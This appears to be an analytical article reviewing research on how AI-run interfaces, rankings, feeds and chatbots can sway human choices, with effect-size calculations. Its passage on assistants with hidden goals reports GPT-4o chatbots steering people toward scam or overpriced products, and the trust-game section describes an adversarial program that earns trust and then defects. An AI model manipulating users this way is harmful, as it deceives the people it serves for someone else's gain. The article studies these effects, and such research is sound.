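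Susser, who adopts Yeung's term, gives the example of Uber, whose app used to show drivers a coloured map of busy areas with the exact bonus for working in each. In October 2015 it kept the colours but removed the figures, so drivers who had learned to follow the colours no longer knew what they would earn. The change exploited a habit, but it didn't require software that could tell one driver from another.

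To do much better than a human designer, an AI would have to find out which details have an effect, predict effects it has not tested, and work out which detail works best on which person. The evidence for each ability is quite different.

### What it costs to find a small effect

Suppose an AI shows one version of a screen to n people and another version to n others, and measures something with a standard deviation of 1. Chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and only a 5% chance of a false alarm. The true difference d then has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

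$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect size (d) | Example from earlier sections | People per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Automatic pension enrolment | 13 |
| 0.2 | The redesigned web page for online courses | 400 |
| 0.05 | Letters and emails from government nudge units | 6,400 |
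| 0.04 | Each of the 100 details in the calculation | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | A detail a quarter as strong | 160,000 |

An effect on a yes-or-no decision takes more people to detect, because the decision shows only which side of the cut-off someone was on. If five pension funds are equally popular, a push of 0.04 standard deviations towards one of them raises its share from 20% to about 21.1%, and detecting that takes about 20,000 people per version. If only 1% of people would choose the fund without the push, detecting the same push takes about 134,000 people per version.

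A large platform can collect that many clicks in an afternoon. A system that runs a million homes can even test details on pension choices. If one home in 25 chooses a fund each year, that gives 40,000 choices, enough to test a detail in about a year. The system can also test many details on the same people by randomising each one separately, if their effects roughly add up.

An AI could also settle for less certainty than a scientist. If it simply keeps whichever version did better, its chance of having kept the right one is

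$$\Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

For an effect of d = 0.04, testing each version on about 570 people is enough to identify the more effective one three times out of four. An AI that set 75 of the 100 details correctly and 25 wrongly would still get half of the full shift, assuming all 100 effects were real.

But this method finds what works on average, and one person makes too few decisions for it to find what works on him. Say the father makes ten small choices a day on the kitchen screen, such as what to cook or which film to watch. Detecting an effect of 0.04 on him alone would take 20,000 choices, or about five and a half years, and his tastes would have to stay the same throughout. He chooses a pension fund perhaps once or twice in his life, and what the system learned from his choice of films might not apply to that decision.

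### Predicting effects without a test

If an AI could predict effects accurately, it would not need all these trials. Human experts have a poor record at this. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcome at once. They tried 54 four-week digital programmes on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. The best performer paid members a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would do best.

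Noise may partly explain the judges' failure. If the 61,000 people had been divided evenly, each programme would have had about 1,100 members. Chance alone shifts the average of a group that size by about 0.03 standard deviations. If all 54 programmes had been equally good, the luckiest would still have looked about 0.07 standard deviations better than the average one. So even a perfect forecaster could not have predicted the exact ranking, and an AI that copied the winner would probably see a smaller effect than the megastudy reported.

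Language models have done better on a different test. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, which together measured 476 effects. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary participants and the material the real ones saw, asked how each would respond, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was .85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was .90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so the model was not just repeating results from its training data.

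If an AI could forecast nudges this well, choosing between them would help much more. In the earlier example, a designer whose predictions correlated at .2 with the true effects could expect an effect of 0.14 from the nudge predicted to work best out of ten. A correlation of .85 would raise that to about 0.46, enough to turn a 50% chance into 68%.

That figure is almost certainly too high for a single decision. The 70 experiments covered many topics, and a model can score well partly by identifying which opinions are easy to shift. Ranking ten layouts of the same pension page is harder. The version of the research published in *Nature* added 15 megastudies with 606 effects, where the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Survey experiments also mostly record what people say, while an AI selling pensions would need to predict what they do.

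Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This matters less for someone choosing between messages, because halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking. Bickley also describes a test of misuse. A model may refuse to write a post that discourages vaccination, but it could still help someone pick the most damaging posts from an existing collection.

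GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and training on behavioural data improves predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a small open model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% better than before the training. A company could do something similar with records of its own customers' choices.

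In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real ones. A company has an easier task than a scientist, since it can use the simulation to shorten a list of candidate details and then test the best few on customers. Forecasting would therefore reduce the testing needed to find effects, even if many forecasts were wrong.

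Predicting one person is much harder than predicting an average. Researchers' "digital twins" are language models that are meant to answer as a particular individual would. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that these twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they model. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, yet on new questions the correlation between twins and people averaged only about .20. Personalising a nudge is harder still, because the AI has to predict how a person's answer would *change* under different conditions.

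### Steering people in laboratory games

A program can also adapt to someone as it interacts with them, without knowing much about them in advance. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that did this in simple games. They trained a neural network to imitate how people play a game, then trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer the imitation towards a chosen result. The adversary could practise on the imitation far more often than on real people. It then played against human volunteers.

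In the first game, people chose repeatedly between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley or sad face then showed whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time.

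The adversary did this mainly by controlling which rewards people saw. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once a player had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, so the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left.

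The adversary trained on the imitation of human players steered 76.4% of the imitation's choices to the target. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm steered only 58.1% of the same imitation's choices. This is good evidence that a model of human behaviour can help a program to steer people. But the model described people in general, and the adversary adapted only to each player's choices and rewards in that game, without a profile of anyone's personality or habits.

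The second game required people to press a key when they saw one shape and to hold back when they saw another. In each run of 350 trials, 10% called for holding back, and the adversary could control only the timing of those trials. People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary set the order and 9.5 when it was random. The adversary did not respond to individual players, so this result shows the value of a well-designed sequence rather than of personalisation.

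In the third experiment, an investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One adversary, playing the trustee, aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary aimed for a fair split and narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

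CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quotes him calling the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiments do show that software can learn effective strategies that nobody programmed into it. They are much weaker evidence about trivial details, because in two of the three games the adversary controlled the rewards. A smiley face was the only evidence players had about which square was better, so it was sensible to follow it, even though the adversary had made it misleading. Only the key-pressing game involved something close to an incidental factor, the order of the trials, and changing that order produced about two extra mistakes in 350 trials.

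The players also had little at stake in each choice, and each player made many of them. The trust game is the closest to the father's situation. If a home system had recommended good recipes and cheap flights for years, he would trust it, and he might accept its suggestion of a pension fund without checking the fees. That trust, rather than the lighting, could give the system considerable leverage over a single serious decision.

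### Do people differ in what moves them?

Personalising a nudge can help only if people differ in how they respond to it. The wide spread of effects between nudge studies may reflect such differences, but it could also have other causes. Suppose two cafeterias put up the same sign recommending salad. One hangs it at the entrance and sells more salad, while the other hangs it behind a pillar and sells the same amount as before. The effects differ even though the customers may be exactly alike.

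A single experiment cannot easily settle the question either. A pre-ticked box might raise the share of people who donate from 50% to 54% because four people in 100 are highly susceptible to defaults and the rest are immune. Or everyone might be equally susceptible, and four in 100 happened to be almost willing to donate that day. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because each person saw only one version of the form.

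One way to separate these possibilities is to write the effect of a nudge on person i at time t as

$$b_{it} = \mu + u_i + v_{it}$$

where μ is the average effect, uᵢ is the part that stays with the person, and vᵢₜ is the part that changes with the moment, such as whether the person is tired. A personal profile can predict only uᵢ. Researchers can estimate it by showing the same people both versions many times, then checking whether those who responded most in the first half of the trials also respond most in the second. Most nudge experiments don't do this.

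We can use the formula for choosing among ten nudges to see roughly how much personalising might add. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lasting part of a person's response varies between nudges with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an AI could predict these responses perfectly, the best of ten nudges would have an effect 0.15 larger than a typical one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 56%. If its predictions correlated with the true responses at only 0.20, as the digital twins' answers did with people's, the gain would be 0.03, enough to raise the chance to 51.2%.

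An AI could also gain influence by knowing when someone is undecided. In the threshold model, a push of 0.1 changes nearly four times as many decisions in an evenly split group as in one where only 5% would act without it. Picking out undecided people would therefore help even if everyone were equally susceptible, and it might not require a detailed psychological profile. If the father has gone back and forth between two funds for ten minutes, the AI on the kitchen screen has a fairly good sign that he is undecided.

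### Tailored messages against uniform ones

The best test of personalisation is a trial that gives some people a version of a message chosen for them and others the version that works best overall. Comparing the personalised version with no message is not enough, because the message might have worked just as well without the tailoring.

In 2020 Eyal Peer and colleagues reported one of the most favourable results. They measured people's decision-making styles and used them to choose which of several nudges each person saw when creating a password. In the best case, the personalised nudges were four times as effective as uniform ones. But people making up a password for an online study have little reason to resist advice about it.

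The gains from targeting look more modest in political advertising. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues used machine learning and earlier tests of advertisements to choose which one each person should see. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, this targeting outperformed other strategies by an average of 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and using more than one fact about each person did not clearly improve the results. So most of the benefit came from sorting people into a few broad groups, which campaigns did long before AI.

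Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts published a study in 2024 in which GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. For some of them, it tailored the message to their demographic and political details as they took part. The tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but tailoring the messages did not make them measurably more persuasive.

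These results don't rule out gains from better models or richer data. A home system would know far more about the father than a survey company does, including when he is tired and what he has bought over the years. The political messages also gave people arguments, and an argument that persuades one reader may persuade most. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with the temperature, lighting or music of a home. Since these have small or doubtful effects on average, it would take a very large trial to learn whom they affect. If the effect differs between two equal halves of a population by as much as the average effect, detecting that difference takes four times as many people as detecting the average. For an average effect of d = 0.04, that is about 80,000 people instead of 20,000.

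### Personal weak spots and European law

In 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques (stimuli that people do not consciously perceive) and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this proposal missed the main danger, which is that machine learning can find and exploit weaknesses in how one particular person makes decisions.

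The argument against focusing on subliminal techniques is convincing. Cohen notes that evidence for their effects is mixed. They are also hard to define, because the faintest sound or briefest image that someone can detect varies between people and with tiredness, hunger and age. If an airline website preselects a paid seat and puts the free option in small print, a careful reader can still find the free option, but many customers will miss it. Cohen worries that software could learn who is likely to miss it, and when.

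Cohen cites a leaked 2017 document in which Facebook's Australian office told advertisers that it could infer when young users felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied targeting people on that basis. The document suggests that a company may be able to detect a vulnerable moment, but not that advertisements work better at that moment. Cohen also cites Dezfouli's experiments, which steered people with rewards and did not search for lasting weaknesses in individuals. The weak results for digital twins and tailored political messages suggest that software is not yet very good at finding such weaknesses. But the law also has to cover future systems, and Cohen's description of the danger fits them better than a ban on subliminal messages does.

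The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly meets these criticisms. Its first ban now covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. The draft applied only to physical or psychological harm, but the final text covers any significant harm, which can include financial loss. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give examples that could apply in the kitchen, such as background sounds or images that alter someone's mood, and persuasive messages tailored to personal data, if they lead to significant harm.

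The second ban now protects individuals as well as groups, but only if they are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so Cohen's objection still applies in part. If the system learned that the father never reads the fee table after nine in the evening, it would have found a personal weakness outside these categories. The first ban might apply, however, if the system used that knowledge to sell him an expensive fund.

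Someone would then have to show that the technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The father could hardly prove this about his own pension. A regulator would have a better chance with the company's test records, because the system could only have learned which arrangement sells a fund by comparing it with others.

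## What have AI-run feeds, rankings and assistants been measured to do?

Companies rarely publish their test records, so most of the public evidence comes from outside researchers. They have built imitation search engines, rearranged real social media feeds and given chatbots hidden goals. Most of these experiments measured what people said they thought or would choose, and only a few measured what people did.

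### Search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on search rankings in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reproduced their paper in testimony to the US Senate. In one experiment, 2,100 Americans read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2010, and said which of them they would vote for. They could then read about both candidates on an imitation of Google with 30 real search results. Everyone got the same results, but a randomly chosen third saw them with pages favouring Gillard mostly first, another third with pages favouring Abbott mostly first, and the rest in a neutral order. Afterwards, everyone said again which candidate they would vote for.

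Epstein and Robertson reported a "vote manipulation power" of 37.1%, which is easy to misread as 37 percentage points. It is the relative increase in the number of people who chose the candidate their ranking favoured, and that number rose from 701 to 961 among the 1,400 people who saw a biased ranking. If p₀ is the share who chose the favoured candidate beforehand and V is the relative increase, then

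$$\text{gain in share} = p_0 V$$

Half of the 1,400 people saw a ranking that favoured Gillard and half saw one that favoured Abbott, so p₀ was about 50% however popular either candidate was. The gain was therefore about 19 points. Leverage, though, compares one setting with the other. After the search, 70% of people chose Gillard if the ranking favoured her and 33% if it favoured Abbott, a gap of 37 points. In the threshold model, that gap corresponds to a push of about one standard deviation, nearly as large as the effect of automatic pension enrolment.

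The choice was very easy to influence because the participants knew almost nothing about either candidate, the election was long over, and they voted straight after reading. Epstein and Robertson therefore ran another experiment during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted and who knew the three main candidates well. This time the relative increase was 10.6%. With three candidates, p₀ is about a third, so the gain was about 3.5 percentage points.

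The paper also gives a higher figure for India, 19.8%, which leaves out 56 people who moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company would not show biased rankings to people who react against them, but the company would have to identify these people in advance. Some voters also change their minds for unrelated reasons, in both directions, so leaving out only those who moved away from the favoured candidate makes chance changes look like an effect of the ranking.

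Epstein has since tested other topics with different colleagues. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used three topics on which participants had no strong views. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports an experiment on the order of YouTube videos about two other Australian politicians. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, asked undecided Americans about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and had some of them search three times. The table converts the results into points and pushes in the threshold model. Where the number of people is not available, the table uses an assumed p₀ of a half, or a third for India.

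| Subject | Relative increase | Gain in points | Push in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian candidates, order of videos | 51.5% | 26 | 0.70 |
| Australian candidates, search results | 37.1% | 19 | 0.48 |
| Fracking | 30.9% | 15 | 0.40 |
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 25.0% | 13 | 0.32 |
| Clinton and Trump, after three searches | 22.6% | 11 | 0.29 |
| Whether people are born gay | 17.8% | 9 | 0.22 |
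| Clinton and Trump, after one search | 14.3% | 7 | 0.18 |
| Indian candidates, during the election | 10.6% | 3.5 | 0.10 |

The effects were smallest for candidates people already knew. Within the American experiment on Gillard and Abbott, the relative increase was also smaller among people who said they knew more about the candidates (19.3%) than among those who knew little (38.7%). Ballot order similarly has less effect when voters know the candidates.

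All of these figures come from undecided people. If one voter in ten were undecided and looked up the candidates, a gain of 7 points among them would add 0.7 points to a candidate's total. That could decide a close election, but it is far below 37%. The experiments on Clinton and Trump and on the three other topics date from 2016, and Epstein's group did not preregister the Clinton and Trump study.

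### Is it the order, or what people read?

A ranking could influence people because they trust the top results more, or because they read those and skip the rest. In the American experiments, participants spent most of their time on the first page, where nearly all the results favoured one side. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. Their 364 participants had mild views on a question such as whether zoos should exist, and each saw a single page of ten results, five for each side. Only the order varied, from well mixed to all five results for one side first.

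In a preregistered study, people changed their minds by about one point on a seven-point scale, and by much the same amount whatever the order of the pages they read. The data favoured no effect of order by nearly nine to one. Draws and colleagues concluded that order alone may have no effect, and that people may instead adopt the view that most of the pages express.

However, the main analysis measured only the size of each person's change, not its direction. Suppose that with a mixed order, half the participants move one point towards zoos and half move one point against them, while with a biased order, everyone moves one point towards zoos. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, even though the biased order has swayed half the group. The result is therefore weaker evidence against an effect of order than it seems.

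A search engine that gives a single answer leaves people less to compare. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues studied the extract that a search engine sometimes displays above its results (*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, 2023). They found that people tended to adopt the position stated in the extract and to repeat its reasoning when they explained their own view.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes similar experiments with answer boxes and with an imitation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. According to Epstein and colleagues, one biased answer from the imitation Alexa raised support for the favoured candidate by 43.8% in relative terms, and six answers raised it by 65.8%. The share of people who suspected bias also rose, from 4.9% to 40.7%. In the team's 2025 experiment, three rounds of biased answers produced a relative increase of 98.6%, which would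 take a candidate from half the group's support to nearly all of it.

We shouldn't expect an assistant to have that effect on a real vote, because the participants had little to go on besides short biographies and the assistant's answers. But the father choosing a pension fund may be in a similar position if everything he knows about the five funds comes from the kitchen screen.

### Social media feeds

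In 2014 Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in 2012, Facebook hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, an effect of d = 0.02. The study became notorious because Facebook had not asked users if they wanted to take part, but it is also an early sign that a feed may do little to change what people do in a week.

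Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested larger changes during the 2020 US election. For different groups of users, they put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or took out political advertisements. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, summarise the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarisation.

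Researchers later ran experiments without the platforms' help, and these did find changes. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which looked for posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. For seven days, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups saw their normal feed.

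Participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings rose by 2.1 points when they saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 when they saw more. The margin of error around each result nearly includes zero, but the results go in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. If the standard deviation of ratings was about 20 points, these effects would be roughly d = 0.1. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

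People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. A mood created this way may therefore fade before it can influence a decision.

Stray and colleagues tried the same approach for longer. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feed or one of five new rankings, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and others added news or posts that might appeal to both parties. Together, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of a decision to 51%.

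That effect is small and may be due to chance, since the team had preregistered ten outcomes and the result only just passes the usual significance test for a single outcome. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the normal ranking on their phones, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

### Why did some feed experiments find nothing?

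The most informative experiment on this question took place on X, which in 2023 let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

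| | Chronological feed throughout | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Overall, switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. Switching the algorithm off did not move views back. The estimated shift was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04, whereas a full reversal would have been 0.12 in the liberal direction.

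Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them posts from conservative activists, and some of them began to follow those activists. They still see the activists' posts after switching to a chronological feed, because it shows posts from the accounts they follow. The Meta study of chronological feeds only switched the algorithm off, so it could have missed influence the algorithm had already had.

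This explanation is plausible, but people on the chronological feed in the X experiment had chosen it, while most of the others had kept the default. The two groups may therefore have reacted differently to the same posts, and the chronological group had only about 1,200 people. X's algorithm also reflects its owner's choices, so a different platform might have no such effect or the opposite one.

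Results also depend on which outcome is measured. X's algorithm changed people's opinions about current events but had no measurable effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other one. Someone may have no settled view of a criminal investigation, but most people have supported the same party for years. The Meta experiments also found no change in polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues did shift feelings about the other party, probably because they targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings. Their extension removed over 90% of the hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts.

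### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can also influence people by putting an opinion into their own sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing either that it is good or that it is bad. The suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the views the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

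Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics such as the death penalty. Biased autocomplete suggestions again moved people's stated views towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the bias. The suggestions shifted views more than similar arguments that people only read. Warnings before or after the task did not remove the effect.

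The comparison with plain text suggests that information alone does not explain the result. People who accept a suggested phrase may come to see the opinion as their own. But both teams measured attitudes just after a short writing task, and neither tested whether anyone voted, bought or signed anything differently. People also rarely write an essay before making a decision such as choosing a pension fund.

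### Interface tricks

A dark pattern is an interface feature that pushes people towards a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. In 2021 the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published a randomised test in which Americans taking an online survey were offered a data protection plan. Participants believed the offer was real and that they would eventually have to pay for the plan, so their answers were closer to real actions than those in most of the search experiments.

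Of people given a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11% signed up. A mild version labelled acceptance as the recommended option and required an extra screen to refuse, and 26% signed up. An aggressive version added more screens and delays, and 42% signed up. In the threshold model, the mild version is a push of about 0.56 standard deviations and the aggressive one about 1.0.

The mild version had almost exactly the same effect as hiding the smaller donations behind a menu did in the British charity experiment. Both made refusing slower, which gave people some reason to give in. The aggressive version hurt the seller by annoying people, while the mild one caused little backlash. Human designers invented these tricks, which don't require AI, but an AI running the kitchen screen could easily use them or discover them by testing what sells.

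### Assistants with hidden goals

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the one at the kitchen screen in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary problems and four possible solutions to each, one good and three harmful. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to cope with an emotional difficulty, such as a quarrel with a close friend. One harmful product was a likely scam, another was overpriced, and the third had a low initial price but a subscription that cost more over time.

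Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the chatbots used GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

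| Moved to a harmful option | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

In the threshold model, the hidden goal shifts choices by about 0.9 standard deviations in each case. The paper's abstract gives different figures for products, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal, which would reduce the shift to about 0.7. The effect size Sabour and colleagues report fits the figures in the table, so the table is probably correct.

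The list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates. GPT-4o seems to have found ways to pursue its goal without the list, which is worrying because a company could give its assistant a sales target without asking it to manipulate anyone. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. Among participants choosing products, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics.

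People in the experiment were easy to steer because they were choosing for an imaginary user, spent no money, and had no brand names to look up. Each combination of assistant and type of problem had only about 39 people. The comparison group talked to an assistant that gave good advice, and 32% of them moved to the best product, compared with 5% of those whose assistant had a hidden goal. So part of the gap comes from honest help, and people with no assistant might have done worse than the first column suggests. This is still the right comparison for measuring leverage, since whoever controls an assistant can decide which kind of advice it gives.

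### Conversations that try to persuade

Much larger trials have tested open persuasion on politics. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published one with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and most of them then talked to a model that argued for it. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points.

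The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so presenting many plausible claims may persuade people even when some are false.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

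The small American effects are consistent with the search experiments, since by then few voters had much left to learn about either candidate. A shift of a few points in support doesn't necessarily change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

### Do arguments move people more than surroundings?

They appear to, by a wide margin. The table shows some of the results in the same unit, along with two from research on priming and nudges.

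| What changed | Push in standard deviations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Priming, in independent replications | 0.00 | Mostly laboratory tasks |
| Letters and emails from government nudge units | 0.05 | Acts |
| Five new rankings of social media feeds | 0.03 | Feelings about political parties |
| X's algorithm, switched on | 0.12 | Political opinions |
| Search ranking, well-known candidates | 0.1 to 0.3 | Stated vote |
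| Search ranking, unfamiliar candidates | 0.5 | Stated vote |
| Mild dark pattern | 0.56 | Signing up |
| Assistant with a hidden goal | 0.7 to 0.9 | Imaginary choice |

But the comparison is unfair. Government letters had to get people to do something, often days later. Participants in the search and assistant experiments only had to give an answer, minutes after a source had presented them with a view and before anyone could contradict it. They also paid attention because the researchers had asked them to, whereas nobody asks shoppers to pay attention to a scent.

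The original priming experiments found effects about as large as those of the assistants with hidden goals, but independent teams couldn't reproduce them. The finding about those assistants isn't settled either, because it comes from a single experiment with 233 people. The two large persuasion trials are much more reliable, because one had tens of thousands of participants and the other covered several countries.

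There is also reason to expect the ranking to hold in better tests. A false statement about a fund's fees bears directly on which fund to pick, while warm air gives no reason to prefer one fund over another. Within the persuasion trials, where the participants and outcomes were the same, facts made a large difference. A fair comparison with surroundings would need the same design. Researchers could randomly vary both the lighting and the assistant's advice for people making one real choice, then measure which mattered more.

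### Has an AI-run room ever swayed a serious decision?

No published experiment seems to have given an AI control of a home, shop or office and measured whether it could sway a serious decision. The closest studies each lack part of that design. In the Delaware dormitories, staff controlled the thermostats remotely, but the outcome measured was the temperature itself. The Dutch beauty chain varied its music, but people chose the tempo in advance and the customers were buying cosmetics. The imitation Alexa didn't control a room. AIs do run the boutique in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm, but without a comparison group, no one can tell from their sales what effect the surroundings have.

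A room at 22 degrees is equally warm whether a person or an AI sets the thermostat, so the weak results for temperature, scent and music should apply to any fixed setting an AI might choose. An AI could do better only by adding something those experiments lacked, such as picking the moment when someone is undecided or adjusting the room for years. No one has measured how much that would add, and it can't be estimated from the results for feeds and assistants, because those come from changing what people read and hear about a subject.

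The missing experiment is possible but would have to be large. Suppose researchers wanted to know whether an AI's control of heat, light and sound in homes could raise one pension fund's share of choices from 20% to 22%. They would need about 6,500 choices made while the AI was trying to promote the fund, and about 6,500 more made with the same equipment on neutral settings. If one home in 25 chooses a fund each year, the experiment would need about 325,000 homes for a year, and all their residents would have to agree to let the AI try to influence their pension choices.

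## What happens when an AI agent makes the choice for the person?

The father could ignore the kitchen screen and tell a software agent to pick a pension fund for him. People increasingly let such agents shop, book and filter for them. The agent opens websites, reads them and clicks, often with nobody watching. A warm kitchen or slow music can't affect it, but it does read the order of a list, a pre-ticked box or a label such as "best seller". If these details affect the agent more than they would affect the father, one too weak to sway him could still decide which fund he gets, and whoever controls the pages the agent reads would have the leverage.

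### A grocery shop for agents

In *Nudging Decision Models* (November 2026), Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues tested three "decision models". These AI models write no text and only give each available option a probability, which makes them fast and cheap. A whole shopping trip took about six seconds and cost about a tenth of a US cent.

Each agent had to buy six groceries, such as milk and pasta, from a mock online shop that offered two products of each kind, one of which was the target. In a third of the runs the shop showed both products neutrally, in a third it preselected the target, and in the rest it labelled the target as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each model completed 600 runs, for a total of 1,800.

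The models chose the target 47–49% of the time without a nudge, 97.5–99.9% when it was the default, and 75–96% when it had the label. In the threshold model, making the target the default gives a push of 2.0 to 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for automatic pension enrolment.

The effect was so large partly because the agents had little other basis for choosing. The shop comes from an experiment on people in *Who can be nudged?*, by Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues, who had checked beforehand that shoppers liked the two products in each pair about equally. The agents' instructions also didn't say what the user preferred. A default that settles a choice between two similar loaves might have no effect if one loaf cost twice as much.

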